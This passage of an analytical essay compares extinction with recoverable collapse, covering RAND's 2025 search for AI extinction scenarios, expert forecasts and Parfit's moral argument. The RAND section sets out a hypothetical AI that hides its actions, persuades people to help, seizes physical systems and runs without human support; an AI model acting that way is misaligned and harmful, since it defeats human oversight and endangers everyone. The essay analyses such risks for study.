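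Rodriguez calls her work a first step and not a decisive one. She sets aside the possibility that survivors never regain their technology, or that centuries of stagnation end in extinction. The risk of extinction from natural causes during such a period is probably small. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, almost all of them without industry. If natural dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping them out each century, they would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long. The true rate is therefore probably lower, which would put the natural risk over 1,000 years without industry below about 1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. Survivors might also inherit nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens that preindustrial humans never faced.

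Even if Rodriguez is right, humanity could survive and still lose almost all its capabilities. A group of 300 people growing by 1% a year would take about 1,700 years to reach today's population. In Henrich's model, a group that small could not sustain the harder skills, so its descendants might have to reinvent much of what the 300 had known.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* looked for any way that AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it, asking only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

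Nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and spread out to all be targeted. The team judged that the resulting fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Engineered pathogens could plausibly cause extinction. A single disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI trying to cause extinction would still have to find a way to kill people in communities that had isolated themselves.

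**Heating the planet** could also cause extinction, but carbon dioxide would not be enough because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team therefore couldn't rule out extinction, but concluded it would be immensely difficult to cause and couldn't happen by accident. An AI system would need four things: an objective that involved causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

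The list of four requirements seems too strict in one respect, because a person or group that wanted to kill everyone could supply the objective, and the AI wouldn't need one of its own. The analysis also covers only three kinds of threat and gives no probability for any of them. The analysis is good evidence that extinction is hard to achieve with known methods, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system might invent.

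Capability loss requires far less than extinction. A country's operators could forget how to run the grid without AI even if the AI system had no objective, controlled no weapons and deceived no one. The nuclear scenario could destroy much of the world's industry and kill billions without causing extinction. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also protect people against some sudden losses, but they wouldn't stop people from losing skills through reliance on AI.

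### What forecasters have been asked

Forecasting studies usually separate extinction from lesser catastrophes by counting deaths. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. This cutoff makes the extinction question easier to define, but it would count some recoverable disasters as extinction.

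| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts on the risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Dividing the extinction forecasts by the catastrophe forecasts gives about 25% for AI experts and 18% for superforecasters, compared with roughly 7% and 2% for nuclear weapons. Both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the ratios are rough because dividing one median by another doesn't give the typical forecaster's own ratio.

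The organisers couldn't score the answers until 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can't show whether the group is right. Like the thresholds of Kemp and colleagues, the tournament's definition of a catastrophe left out economic collapses that kill few people.

The institute's 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, came closer to covering capability loss, because its definition of existential catastrophe included "unrecoverable collapse". This meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the 11 participants who were worried about AI and 0.12% among the 11 sceptics.

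That output threshold is less than 1% of today's world economy. A civilization stuck forever at a tenth of today's output would stay well above it, despite having lost most of its economic capacity. The study also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being. The groups' estimates were much closer on this question, at roughly 40% and 30%. The sceptics' optimism about extinction may therefore partly reflect a belief that serious harm would come later or take another form. But the question changed both the outcome and the period, so we can't tell from the answers which change mattered more.

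Another survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), asked AI researchers about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The question covers disempowerment, which extinction forecasts leave out, but it combines the two outcomes, so a researcher who feared only disempowerment could give the same answer as one who feared only extinction. A more useful survey would ask separately about extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a long but recoverable loss of capability in which few people die.

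### Why the difference matters morally

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end a human history that might otherwise continue for a billion years.

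Parfit's conclusion depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Let the lives of everyone alive today be worth 1 unit and the possible future $F$ units, and let $r$ be the chance that the surviving 1% recover. Assume that a future without recovery is worth nothing. Killing 99% of people then loses $0.99 + (1-r)F$, and killing the rest loses another $0.01 + rF$. If $F$ is very large, the last 1% of deaths are the greater loss only if recovery is more likely than not. With $F$ at 1,000 and a 90% chance of recovery, the losses are about 101 and 900 units. With a 20% chance, they are about 801 and 200. For someone who shares Parfit's view of the future, a collapse is almost as bad as extinction if recovery is very unlikely.

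Humanity's future could be very long. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* describes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity survives another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it survives for 100 trillion. Together, these assumptions give an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving for 100 trillion years, so the estimate is only as reliable as that guess.

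Parfit's reasoning also assumes that it is good for more happy people to exist. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On these views, people who are never born aren't deprived of anything, so killing 99% of humanity does about 99% of the harm of extinction, and killing the last 1% adds about 1%. A capability loss that leaves billions of living people hungry is still terrible on these views, but their implications for later generations are less clear. A collapse would change who had children with whom, so most people born afterwards would not have existed without it, and a strict person-affecting view may not count their poorer lives as a harm to them.

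Greaves notes that views that put preventing suffering far ahead of creating happiness are less likely to treat early extinction as bad. On such a view, a permanent collapse into hunger and violence could be worse than a painless extinction, because the suffering would go on. Some people think human extinction would be good overall because of how people treat other animals. Greaves points out that people who reject the usual view of extinction may still agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover would be a catastrophe. For them, the definition would need a benchmark other than "about as bad as extinction."

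The case for preventing capability loss therefore depends less on disputed views about future people than the case for giving extinction special priority does. Spare transformers and operators who can restart a grid by hand protect people alive now, which nearly every moral view counts as a benefit. The disagreement matters more when money is limited. A follower of Parfit might fund a programme that would slightly reduce the chance of extinction over one that would save 100 million people from a temporary collapse, while someone with a person-affecting view would usually do the opposite.
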